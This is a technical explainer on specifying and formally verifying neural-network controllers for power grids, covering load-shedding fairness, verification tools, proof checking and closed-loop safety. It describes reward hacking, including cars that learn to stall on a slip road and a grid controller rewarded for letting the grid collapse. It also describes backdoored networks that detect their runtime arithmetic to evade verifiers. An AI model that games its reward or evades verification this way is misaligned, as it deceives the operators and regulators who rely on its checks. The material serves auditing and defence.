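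Hard limits, objectives and division rules are the three kinds of claim that determine what belongs in *F*(*x*). Hard limits must always hold: each station produces between 0 and 100 MW, no district loses more than it demands, and supply equals the demand that remains. An objective needs a tolerance for the optimality gap. If the tolerance were 1 per cent, the repaired dispatch of the two-station grid would fail because its gap is 2.8 per cent. A division rule sets how districts share a shortage, for instance by requiring each to lose the same proportion of its demand, to within one percentage point.

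Keeping the three claims separate helps because a controller can respect every limit, keep costs low and still black out Centre every time. Written this way, each claim is also precise enough for someone to try to prove.

### A requirement over time

Some duties concern a sequence of events. The frequency of Britain's alternating current should stay close to 50 hertz (Hz), and it falls when demand exceeds supply. The statutory limits are 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, and the operational limits are 49.8 and 50.2 Hz, according to Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani (2025), in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements*. They express such requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements that change over time. The symbol □ with a time range means "at every moment in this range", and ◇ means "at some moment in this range". With *h* for the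 frequency and time in seconds after station B fails, a requirement could read:

□[0, 1800] (49.5 ≤ *h* ≤ 50.5) and ◇[0, 60] □[0, 1740] (49.8 ≤ *h* ≤ 50.2)

In words, the frequency must stay within the statutory limits for half an hour, return to the operational limits within one minute, and then stay there for 29 minutes. The frequency limits are Britain's, but the times are illustrative.

The notation also lets an auditor calculate a margin. For □, the margin is the smallest distance from the limit at any moment. For ◇, it is the best result among the possible starting moments, and for "and" it is the smaller of the two parts' margins. Suppose the frequency dips to 49.62 Hz, recovers within 40 seconds and then varies between 49.88 and 50.05 Hz. The first part holds by 0.12 Hz and the second by 0.08 Hz, so the margin is 0.08 Hz. A negative margin would indicate a violation and its size,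 which is more useful than a pass or fail result.

### Three answers to one shortage

Engineers can usually agree on the frequency limits but not on who should go without power. With station B out, the operator must shed 50 of the 150 MW demanded. A proportional rule cuts every district by a third, which takes 20 MW from North, 16.7 MW from Centre and 13.3 MW from South.

Now suppose that 20 MW of Centre's demand comes from a hospital that must keep its supply. The rule then divides the cut over the other 130 MW, so each unprotected customer loses 38.5 per cent. The cuts become 23.1, 11.5 and 15.4 MW. North and South take larger cuts to protect a hospital in Centre, though their residents may well use it.

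Rotation cuts power to whole blocks of customers in turn. For example, an operator might divide the grid into 15 blocks of 10 MW, with six in North, five in Centre and four in South, and cut five blocks at a time for three hours. If the operator starts in North, that district loses 50 MW for the first three hours and the others lose nothing. After nine hours every block has been cut once, and each district's average cut matches its proportional cut.

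| Rule | North (60 MW) | Centre (50 MW) | South (40 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Equal shares of demand | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Equal shares, hospital exempt | 23.1 | 11.5 | 15.4 |
| Rotation, first three hours | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation, average over nine hours | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Each district does best under a different one of the first three rules: North under equal amounts, Centre under the hospital exemption and South under equal shares. All three rules are defensible, and no calculation can show which is right, so the choice is political. Researchers who study limits on household solar power face the same choice. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) distinguishes equal limits from proportional ones, and both from the utilitarian approach, which maximises total welfare regardless of who gets it.

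Rotation also requires the network's input *x* to include a record of earlier cuts, because present demand does not determine whose turn it is. An auditor needs the same record, because the first three hours alone would suggest that the controller discriminates against North.

A cut that is divided fairly between districts can still be unfair to households. For example, the operator could take Centre's 16.7 MW from the same streets every time. *Fairly Wired* (2025) criticises most research on load shedding for dividing the cut among connection points on the grid, which is often unfair to individual homes. A division rule therefore has to specify the unit it applies to, such as districts or households.

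### Priorities that nobody approved

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) is Britain's written rule for prolonged electricity shortages. Each network operator divides its unprotected customers into 18 blocks with about 5 per cent of demand each, and disconnects each block for three hours at a time. If block K was the last to lose power in one emergency, block L is disconnected first in the next. Protected sites include essential energy infrastructure, hospitals with emergency departments, waterworks and prisons. An industrial plant can also qualify for protection if repeated power cuts would cause damage worth at least 10 per cent of its fixed assets.

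Ofgem's (2026) decision on a related rule for shorter emergencies states that customers can find their block's letter on their electricity bills. Customers can also read the order of priority, so they can object to it. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* states that households on the Priority Services Register, which is for people who need extra help, remain in the rota. Someone who depends on a dialysis machine at home can therefore ask why a steelworks may qualify for protection when they do not.

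A learned controller's priorities follow from the objective that engineers chose for training, not from an explicit list, and the engineers may not realise that they set any. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) gives the example of a program that minimises transmission losses and so tends to cut off remote places first, because power travels further to reach them.

A small difference in cost can determine which district loses power. Suppose the penalty is $10,000 for every megawatt cut in any district, but South lies at the end of a long line, so cutting a megawatt there saves an extra $1 in losses. The cheapest way to cut 50 MW is to black out all of South, which yields 40 MW, and take the other 10 MW from the remaining two districts. A regulator who read only that the controller "minimises unserved demand and losses" could not tell that South would be cut first.

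Engineers who include fairness in the objective must choose numbers for it. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (2024) uses one parameter to control how evenly power cuts are spread and another to limit how closely they may follow certain features of the loads. Changing these settings changes who loses power, so a regulator should approve their values.

The same method protects critical customers by capping the share of supply that the controller may cut at each point on the grid. A cap of 60 per cent on Centre would keep at least 20 MW flowing there. However, the proportional rule cuts only a third of Centre's supply, so the cap would leave the cuts unchanged at 20, 16.7 and 13.3 MW. The cap also would not ensure that the remaining power reaches the hospital. Two engineers told to protect the hospital could therefore build controllers whose cuts in Centre differ by 5 MW,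 and both could say that they had followed the instruction.

### How specifications fail

The simplest failure is a missing requirement. Britain's older emergency tools let the system operator order cuts of up to 20 per cent of demand with little or no notice. The network companies carried out the orders using preset blocks of customers, so the same customers lost power each time. A controller could have obeyed every order and still produced this result, because it was not required to take previous emergencies into account. In July 2026 Ofgem approved a rotation protocol for shortages that the system operator can foresee at least eight hours ahead. The protocol rotates 14 of the 18 blocks and reserves the other four for sudden emergencies, so customers in those four are still the most exposed to cuts without warning.

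New requirements can have gaps too. The UK Government's code allows up to an hour for switching after a nominal three-hour cut, so a natural requirement for ordinary rotation is "every block that loses power must get it back within four hours". A controller could satisfy this by reconnecting a block for one minute and cutting it off again, so the specification also needs a minimum time for the block to stay connected.

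Another failure is a domain that is too narrow. If station A's output also fell to 10 MW, the shortage would be 140 MW, but only 130 MW of demand is unprotected. No allocation could then satisfy the rule with the hospital exemption, and *F*(*x*) would be empty. Under the British code, if there is too little power even for the protected sites, network operators may use their discretion, with priority for saving lives and preventing disasters. A neural network has no such discretion and will still return three numbers. Its specification should therefore require the software around it to recognise inputs outside the domain and hand control to a person or a simple fallback rule. A company might also be tempted to leave double failures out of *X* to make the claims easier to prove, although customers most need the rule during double failures.

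A domain can also leave out other control systems. Automatic relays in Britain disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far. The older manual cuts normally affected different areas from the relays, so each could work without weakening the other. Ofgem notes that the new rota lacks this separation and leaves the problem to later work. If the rota has already disconnected an area, a relay there has less demand left to remove. The four reserved blocks make it less likely that the rota and the relays will operate at once, but a specification for the rota alone would not reveal the problem.

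### Rewards with unintended solutions

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward from a flawed training environment, in which a bug or an omission lets the model avoid the task. The two flaws need different fixes, so an auditor should examine both the reward and the environment.

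*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed. Small networks learned to merge from the slip road, while larger ones learned to stop there and never join the motorway. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and two on the slip road. If the two merge and everyone slows to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If the two stop and the other 20 continue at 60 km/h, the average is 54.5 km/h, so stopping earns a higher reward even though two cars never arrive.

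Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the damage in the same simulator with a score based on total journey time, where a lower number is worse. Cars that imitated human drivers scored −2,280. Cars trained on average speed scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the imitators, and cars trained directly on journey time scored −930. Average speed seemed a sensible measure because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary human driving. That relationship failed only when training pushed the cars into behaviour that human drivers hardly ever show, so tests on historical data would not have exposed the flaw.

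Laidlaw and colleagues partly remedied the problem by penalising the cars for getting into situations that are rare in human driving. The score improved to −1,150, although the reward was still average speed. A grid company could also penalise a controller for departing from its operators' past decisions, but the controller would then tend to repeat any unfairness in those decisions.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, and five of them led to worse results on the true goal. In four of the five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network was large enough. A regulator that has approved a small controller should therefore not assume a larger one with the same reward will behave the same way.

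Badly scaled penalties are especially dangerous on a power grid. Suppose a controller loses one point for every five-minute step of strained operation, and the simulation stops if the grid collapses. Keeping the grid running for 100 strained steps would lose 100 points, while letting it collapse immediately would lose only one. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) uses a reward that is positive in most situations to avoid this incentive.

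As Laidlaw and colleagues object, adding constraints to a reward only moves the difficulty to choosing the right constraints, and the one-minute reconnection shows how easily a constraint can go wrong. But an auditor can compare the controller's outputs directly with a written constraint, whereas checking a reward requires predicting how a controller trained on it will behave.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a way to repair the reward itself. The method pairs runs of the trained controller with runs of a reference controller and learns a correction from answers about which run in each pair is better. On the motorway and three other tasks, it matched or beat the alternatives. However, the answers came from a computer programmed with the true goal, and in a real shortage the residents of North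 and South would probably answer differently. The correction is also a neural network, so nobody can read the resulting rule. A regulator should treat even a repaired reward as part of the training method and judge the controller against the separate, written claims.

### Who should write the rule

Operators have a good case for writing the rules, because they know which customers they can disconnect separately and how quickly. In Britain the system operator, NESO, developed the rotation protocol with the industry and proposed it in November 2024. NESO argued that it would prevent any one customer from losing power for too long. An industry panel supported the proposal unanimously, and Ofgem approved it 20 months after NESO submitted it.

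But operators also have their own interests. Network companies warned that rota cuts might make them miss licence obligations or performance incentives, and asked for relief, which Ofgem provided by changing its guidance. The request was reasonable, since the companies would be following orders, but a company that also writes the division rule could make its own task easier at its customers' expense.

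Texas leaves less to the operator's discretion. The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires the state's utility commission to divide cuts among utilities according to their past seasonal peak demand. If North, Centre and South were separate utilities with past peaks of 90, 50 and 60 MW, a total cut of 50 MW would be divided into 22.5, 12.5 and 15 MW. A rule that calls for "proportional" cuts needs to state what they are proportional to. Utility Dive reports that a 2025 law also obliges data centres and other large, non-critical customers to accept cuts in such emergencies. The operator's own procedures still affect how cuts are divided. A revision described in ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) lets customers who volunteer to cut their demand early be counted differently in the tables that divide the shortage.

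The people whose electricity is cut have the least say in the rules. The UK Government promises to consult an energy resilience group, the system operator, network operators and the generators affected before amending its emergency code, but the code does not mention residents. For security reasons, the public can see only a redacted summary of the rotation protocol. In Texas, a power-industry association and a gas producer tried to influence a 2026 case about cuts to a data centre. According to Utility Dive, the commission's staff argued that neither had legal standing, and the final order did not address their arguments. A household would probably find it no easier to have its arguments considered.

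Operators should state which cuts are physically possible, and a regulator or legislature should choose among them after consulting the public, because the choice is political and voters can hold a government to account for it. Engineers can then turn the decision into a formula. Few residents could judge the formula, so the regulator should publish it with worked examples of shortages, like the one above. These would show the people of Centre how much power they would lose without revealing anything about the grid's defences.

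## Proving limits on what the network can output

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a limit holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no test covers. It treats the network as one long formula, which is why the auditor needs the weights. The proof covers one output at a time, so it does not show how the grid behaves as each output affects the next.

### How the proofs work

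Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, work best on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = 60 + 20·ReLU(*x*) − 20·ReLU(*x* − 0.5), with *x* between 0 and 1.

Suppose that *x* is demand, from the lowest expected level to the highest, that *y* is a power station's output in megawatts, and that the specification forbids anything above 75 MW. As *x* rises to 0.5, only the first ReLU is active and *y* climbs from 60 to 70. After that, the second ReLU cancels any further rise, keeping *y* at 70. So *y* never exceeds the limit, but a verifier needs a way to prove this that also works for networks with thousands of ReLUs.

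Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) adds variables that must be whole numbers to an ordinary linear programme. The first ReLU simply returns *x*, which is never negative. For the second, let *h* be its output and *b* a switch that must be 0 or 1, with

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *x* − 0.5, *h* ≤ 0.5*b* and *h* ≤ *x* − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *b*).

With *b* = 0, *h* must be 0 and *x* can be at most 0.5. With *b* = 1, *h* must equal *x* − 0.5 and *x* must be at least 0.5. These inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly, so the solver finds the true maximum of 60 + 20*x* − 20*h*, which is 70.

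A network with 300 ReLUs that could each be on or off has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them in bulk, but Giraud and colleagues write in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* that the exact method, mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), is typically restricted to moderately sized networks and linear constraints. The equations for alternating current multiply variables together, which often makes the problem intractable. MILP also can't represent smooth curves exactly, so it can only approximate networks that contain them, such as the dispatch networks that Klamkin and colleagues trained.

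Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest version tracks the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *y* is at most 60 + 20 − 0 = 80. This upper bound is valid, but it doesn't settle whether *y* stays within the 75 MW limit. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same *x*. The first reaches 1 only at *x* = 1, while the second is 0 only up to *x* = 0.5.

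A better method, CROWN, keeps *x* in the formula and replaces the bend in each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Any line α(*x* − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the second ReLU, so

*y* ≤ 60 + 20*x* − 20α(*x* − 0.5).

The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 1, where it equals 80 − 10α. A slope of 0 gives 80 again, but a slope of 1 gives 70 and proves the limit. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes automatically. In a deep network the errors from many such lines accumulate, and sometimes no choice of slopes is good enough to prove the limit.

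Branch and bound then splits the problem into smaller ones. For *x* up to 0.5, the second ReLU is off and *y* = 60 + 20*x*, which is at most 70. For *x* from 0.5 upwards, both ReLUs are on and *y* = 60 + 20*x* − 20(*x* − 0.5) = 70. The two pieces cover the whole range, so *y* never exceeds 70. Splitting would not have been enough with the simplest bounds, which still give an upper limit of 80 on the second piece. Modern verifiers therefore combine splitting with linear formulas.

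A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a ReLU, with the ReLU on in one piece and off in the other. Splitting on ReLUs suits networks with many inputs, since halving the range of each of the 4,895 demands in the European grid model once would create 2⁴⁸⁹⁵ pieces. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It stops when it has proved the limit on every piece, when it finds an input that breaks the limit (a counterexample), or when it runs out of time.

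### From aircraft to power grids

The field's first well-known test was aircraft collision avoidance. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that adds case splits on ReLUs to the simplex method. They applied it to 45 networks trained to do the job of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Goodloe cites as having a precise specification. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. It scores five turn advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. Checking a property on one network took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

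Verifying the same networks is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers solved all 186 aircraft problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds on each of the first 46 proofs on the list. The counterexamples matter as much as the proofs because an engineer can replay each one and see what the network does wrong.

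α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. It proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, far more than any dispatch network needs. But each of those properties concerned small changes to a single picture, and a wide input range can be a bigger obstacle than a large network.

That caveat also applies to the competition's power-grid problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved 68 out of 69. The networks in these problems predict solutions to alternating-current optimal power flow, and the properties cap how far a prediction may violate the power balance or the line, station or voltage limits. Each problem starts from a pattern of demand known to have a feasible solution and lets demand vary around it. The researchers who supplied the problems chose the size of the variation and the tolerated violation by checking whether a simple search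 could easily break the property. A solved problem therefore shows only that violations stay within a chosen tolerance near one feasible demand pattern, whereas a regulator needs to know what happens across the whole operating domain.

### Proved ceilings for whole grids

Giraud and colleagues attempted the wider question on test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. A bus is a point where lines, power stations or customers connect. Each load could vary from 60 to 100 per cent of its nominal value. They held out 5,000 cases for ordinary testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 ReLUs each, so they were no larger than the ones Klamkin and colleagues trained.

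The team used α,β-CROWN to find the worst-case violation by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Suppose an auditor knows only that the maximum of *y* in the two-ReLU network lies between 60 and 80. The auditor first asks the verifier to prove *y* ≤ 70, and it succeeds. The auditor then tries *y* ≤ 65, and the verifier finds a counterexample at *x* = 0.5, where *y* = 70. Since *y* reaches 70 but cannot exceed it, the maximum is exactly 70. If the second attempt had timed out, 70 would still be a valid upper bound, but the auditor would not know how close it was to the true maximum.

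The table gives results for the networks that predict voltages. For each grid, the researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a penalty for its proved ceilings. The figures show how far the worst case exceeds a limit, in per unit (pu).

| Grid and limit | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proved ceiling | Training with verification: worst in tests | Training with verification: proved ceiling |
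|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses, station output | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses, station output | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses, station output | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses, station output | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| 793 buses, voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the worst result found in tests and the proved ceiling. For the ordinary network on the 118-bus grid, that range is 1.21 to 70.98 pu. If 1 pu is 100 MW, as is usual for these test grids, the ceiling is 7,098 MW, which is more than the 4,242 MW that all the grid's customers together use at nominal load.

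Much of that figure is probably an artefact of the time limit. The researchers stopped each search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, and they expect more time would lower the ceilings. But a huge violation is still possible, because these networks predict voltages and a station's output is calculated from them. Where the line between two buses has very low reactance, a voltage error of 0.01 pu can become a current error of about 50 pu. With a ceiling this high, an auditor can't tell whether the network has a dangerous flaw or the verifier needed more time.

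Training with verification narrowed the range considerably. After a short period of ordinary training, the researchers added CROWN's ceilings to the loss that training minimises. Halfway through, they also set half of the weights to zero. On the 118-bus grid, the ceiling fell to 2.32 pu, but the worst violation in tests rose from 1.21 to 1.48 pu. The tests therefore give no evidence that the new network behaves better, but its true worst case is now known to lie between 1.48 and 2.32 pu, a range narrow enough for a regulator to use.

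Training with the penalty had modest drawbacks. The network's average cost went from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent away from the optimum on the 118-bus grid, and training took 28 hours instead of 20 on the 793-bus grid. But the penalty averaged the ceilings over all stations, which left some stations with much higher ceilings than others. On the 118-bus grid, the proved violation was below 0.5 per cent of the station's capacity for more than 70 per cent of the station limits, but it was 10.83 per cent for one station. A regulator should ask for the largest value as well as the average.

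On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations fell from 53.0 to 0.35 pu. Normal voltage is close to 1 pu and operators usually keep it within about 10 per cent of that, so a violation of 0.35 pu would still be far too large for a grid in service. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound might need to be lower. They achieved full compliance in some cases, including all line limits on the 57-bus grid.

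Excess station output is easier to deal with because ordinary code can cap each station at its limit. However, the cap changes the flows elsewhere on the grid, so the voltages and line flows in the proof would no longer match the actual ones. The company should therefore prove its claims for the network and the cap together.

When a network predicts the stations' power instead, a conventional power-flow calculation then balances supply and demand. The verifier cannot analyse this calculation because it works by repeated approximation, so the team could prove limits only on the network's direct outputs, which are the stations' power and voltages. The team could not prove limits on line flows, and in tests on the three larger grids these networks overloaded lines.

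### A limit that nobody proved

The voltage network trained with verification on the 793-bus grid met 98.7 per cent of active load (the power that does useful work) when the researchers added up the whole system, but 84.9 per cent when they measured the error at each load separately. The figures differ because, in the total, a surplus in one place cancels a shortfall in another. Suppose a network's voltages imply 70 MW for North, which needs 60 MW, and 40 MW for Centre, which needs 50 MW, while South gets the 40 MW it needs. The total matches the 150 MW needed, but North has 10 MW too much and Centre has 10 MW too little. These errors add up to 20 MW, so load by load the network meets only 86.7 per cent.

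None of the proofs covers this error. They limit station output, voltages and line flows, but the researchers measured the mismatch at each load only in tests. Training with verification made it worse, since the ordinary network had scored 89.5 per cent load by load. A company that trains a network to satisfy the published proofs may therefore shift its errors to quantities it was not asked to prove limits on. Supply at each load matters more to the residents of Centre than any of the limits in the table, so a regulator should require a proof for it too.

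Rules about how a burden is shared can also go on the list, especially if the designers plan for them. If a load-shedding network outputs the fraction of each district's demand to cut, "the fractions differ by at most one percentage point" is a simple linear claim. If it outputs megawatts, the same claim involves multiplying one district's cut by another's demand, which makes the proof harder. A regulator can ask for a network that outputs fractions before the supplier starts training.

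### When a proof does not hold in practice

Rounding is the subtlest problem. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A computer that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. If the network multiplies this result by 50, two machines running the same network could send a station instructions 50 MW apart.

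Honest training is unlikely to produce such numbers, but a dishonest contractor could choose them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine that runs them and change their behaviour to match. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, so a proof in exact arithmetic is not a complete defence against backdoors.

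*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) proposes either modelling the rounding correctly in both the verifier and the installed software, or using quantised networks, whose coarser numbers avoid the problem. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the rounded output, which the first option requires, take much more computing than guarantees about the exact one. For an honestly trained network, an auditor can usually allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, say 74.9 MW instead of 75.

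Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as wrong, because the verdict was incorrect or the tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one wrong result, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples.

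The competition probably misses some false "safe" verdicts, which are the dangerous kind of error. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, and when two tools disagree, they accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false "safe" verdict therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of problems are designed to catch these errors. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other hides counterexamples where the usual searches tend to miss them. A regulator could include similar problems when it tests a company's verifier.

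An auditor should also find out what a tool's "safe" verdict means. SobolBox, one of the entrants, samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports "safe" if none that it finds breaks the limit. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, meaning they are not proofs. They may still be good evidence, but a company that wrote only "verified" in its safety case would hide the lack of proof.

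A company can also hide timeouts by reporting only the proofs that finished, and the unfinished cases may well include the inputs that matter most. When a competition organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each, 2,994 runs (about 5 per cent) did not finish. For one classifier the share was 14 per cent, although all the classifiers had been trained in a way designed to make proofs possible.

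The most serious gap may be in the domain the proof covers. On the two-station grid, the range of 60 to 100 per cent corresponds to a total demand between 90 and 150 MW. The networks that Giraud and colleagues trained receive only the loads as inputs, so the proof cannot cover a station or line that is out of service. The domain excludes the night when station B fails and a cold evening when demand exceeds its nominal value.

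The same domain is also too wide. It includes cases where North is at 60 per cent and Centre at 100, although neighbouring loads usually rise and fall together, including in the researchers' own training data. An unrealistic combination might cause a high ceiling. When the researchers narrowed the range towards 80 per cent of nominal load, violations nearly vanished for the networks that predict power, but large ones remained for the networks that predict voltages. The researchers attribute these remaining violations to loose bounds on the nonlinear equations.

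Adding emergencies to the domain will take a lot of computing. One machine would need 56 days to prove a single limit separately for the loss of each of the European grid model's 16,049 lines. This assumes 300 seconds for each search, the time allowed on the 793-bus grid. Many machines can share the work, and a regulator could begin with the failures that operators already plan for.

### Proofs that someone else can check

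If a company reports a violation, anyone with the network can confirm it by running the counterexample. But verifiers usually provide no evidence for a "safe" verdict, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They report that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines of code, too much for a regulator to inspect with confidence. AI coding tools will make inspection even less realistic. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition with no wrong results, took two months to build with the coding assistant Claude Code.

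A verifier can instead write a log of its proof for a much simpler program to check. For the two-ReLU network, the log would list the two pieces, *x* ≤ 0.5 and *x* ≥ 0.5, with the multipliers for each. On the lower piece, the checker multiplies *x* ≤ 0.5 by the listed multiplier, 20, and adds 60 to both sides, which gives 60 + 20*x* ≤ 70. The left-hand side is *y*, so *y* is at most 70 and cannot exceed 75. The checker does the same on the upper piece and confirms that the two pieces cover the whole range. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a piece contains no violation and every ReLU on it is fixed as on or off. The verifier may take hours to find the right splits and multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

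*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this approach for a verifier called Marabou. If a rounding error leads Marabou to a false "safe" verdict, the check fails and the user gets a warning. But the first checker was a C++ program that also rounded its numbers, and nobody had proved it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with a checker that uses exact arithmetic. They used the theorem prover Imandra to prove that whenever the new checker accepts a log, no violation exists. The new checker took on average 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking, which is acceptable for a one-time approval.

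Duong and colleagues designed a log format that is less dependent on one verifier. It records which ReLUs the verifier fixed as on or off in each piece, and they adapted two leading verifiers to produce it. They tested their 800-line checker on 400 problems with 16 networks, the largest of which had several thousand ReLUs and millions of weights. The checker still relies on a commercial solver, Gurobi, for the linear programme on each piece. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against an error in any one.

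Logs can become very long because each split may double the number of pieces. Nobody knows a general way to keep them short, and finding one would settle a major open question in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) still reports average reductions of 37 to 82 per cent in log size and 30 to 88 per cent in checking time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the limit for a simplified network, then adds a proof that the simplified network's outputs include every output the original can produce.

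Other researchers have tried to make the verification software trustworthy. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves correct the part of a verifier that divides the input range. If a bug there made the program lose the upper piece of the two-ReLU network's input range, it would report a limit for all inputs after examining only half of them. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that examine each piece. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses the risk that the network in the proof differs from the one that runs. It uses a single definition, written in the proof language Lean, both to run the network and to check proofs about it, though the fast low-level code remains outside the proof.

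These tools do not yet cover the most important results for power grids. The checkers by Desmartin and colleagues and by Duong and colleagues handle piecewise-linear networks, such as those built with ReLUs, but the voltage-predicting networks need equations that multiply voltages by currents, so neither checker could confirm the ceiling of 2.32 pu. They are better suited to limits on the direct outputs of a ReLU network, such as a station's power, and regulators could start by requiring logs for these limits. The competition's organisers do not yet require logs for "safe" verdicts, but describe them as a longer-term goal.

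Without any new research, a company could publish the domain and every property it tried to prove, with the result of each attempt, including timeouts. VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, already provides a standard format for this. Its older version had no precise grammar, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a precise grammar and can also express claims about two runs of the same network, for example that swapping the demands of two districts swaps their cuts.

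The regulator should keep the proof logs with a digital fingerprint of the installed network, and get the checker from someone other than the verifier's developers. Residents could then read what the company had proved and for which conditions, and would notice if the failure of station B was missing. They could not repeat the check, because the checker needs the network's weights, which the log leaves out. Unless the company publishes the network, someone with access to it has to run the checker and publish the result.

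## Proving that the controlled system stays safe over time

A network can respect every limit on its output and still cause an accident, because each output changes the situation that the network faces next. Take a reservoir whose gates a network controls. In each time step the level *x* rises by the inflow *w* and falls by the release *u*, so the next level is

*x* + *w* − *u*.

The inflow is between 0 and 0.5, the release is never negative, and a level of 10 or more is unsafe. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network always sets the release between 0 and 2, the range the gates can handle. A network that always releases 0.4 satisfies this limit, but if the inflow stays at 0.5, the level rises by 0.1 per step, and a reservoir that starts at 9 reaches 10 after ten steps.

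A proof of safety over time has to cover the closed loop. Engineers can either calculate every state the system could reach or find a boundary it can't cross.

### Calculating every reachable state

Reachability analysis starts with a range of possible states and calculates a range that contains every state the system could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new range. If none of the ranges includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. Unlike a simulation run, one calculation covers all the starting levels and inflows.

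The weakness of the method is that its errors accumulate. Suppose the network releases ReLU(*x* − 8.4), so it lets out everything above a level of 8.4. From any level between 9 and 9.5, the next level is exactly 8.4 + *w*, so it lies between 8.4 and 8.9 and stays in that range from then on. A tool that uses the simplest kind of bound propagation gets a different answer:

| Step | True range of levels | Calculated range |
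|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 to 9.5 | 9 to 9.5 |
| 1 | 8.4 to 8.9 | 7.9 to 9.4 |
| 2 | 8.4 to 8.9 | 6.9 to 9.9 |
| 3 | 8.4 to 8.9 | 5.4 to 10.4 |

In the first step, the release is between 0.6 and 1.1. The tool combines the highest level, 9.5, with the smallest release, 0.6, although the network never releases so little at that level. By the third step, the calculated range includes 10, so the tool can't prove that the reservoir is safe, even though it is.

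Better tools reduce this error by keeping a formula that links the release to the level, much as CROWN does inside a network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest competition for closed-loop verifiers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The easier problems took seconds. For instance, the tools needed at most 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down.

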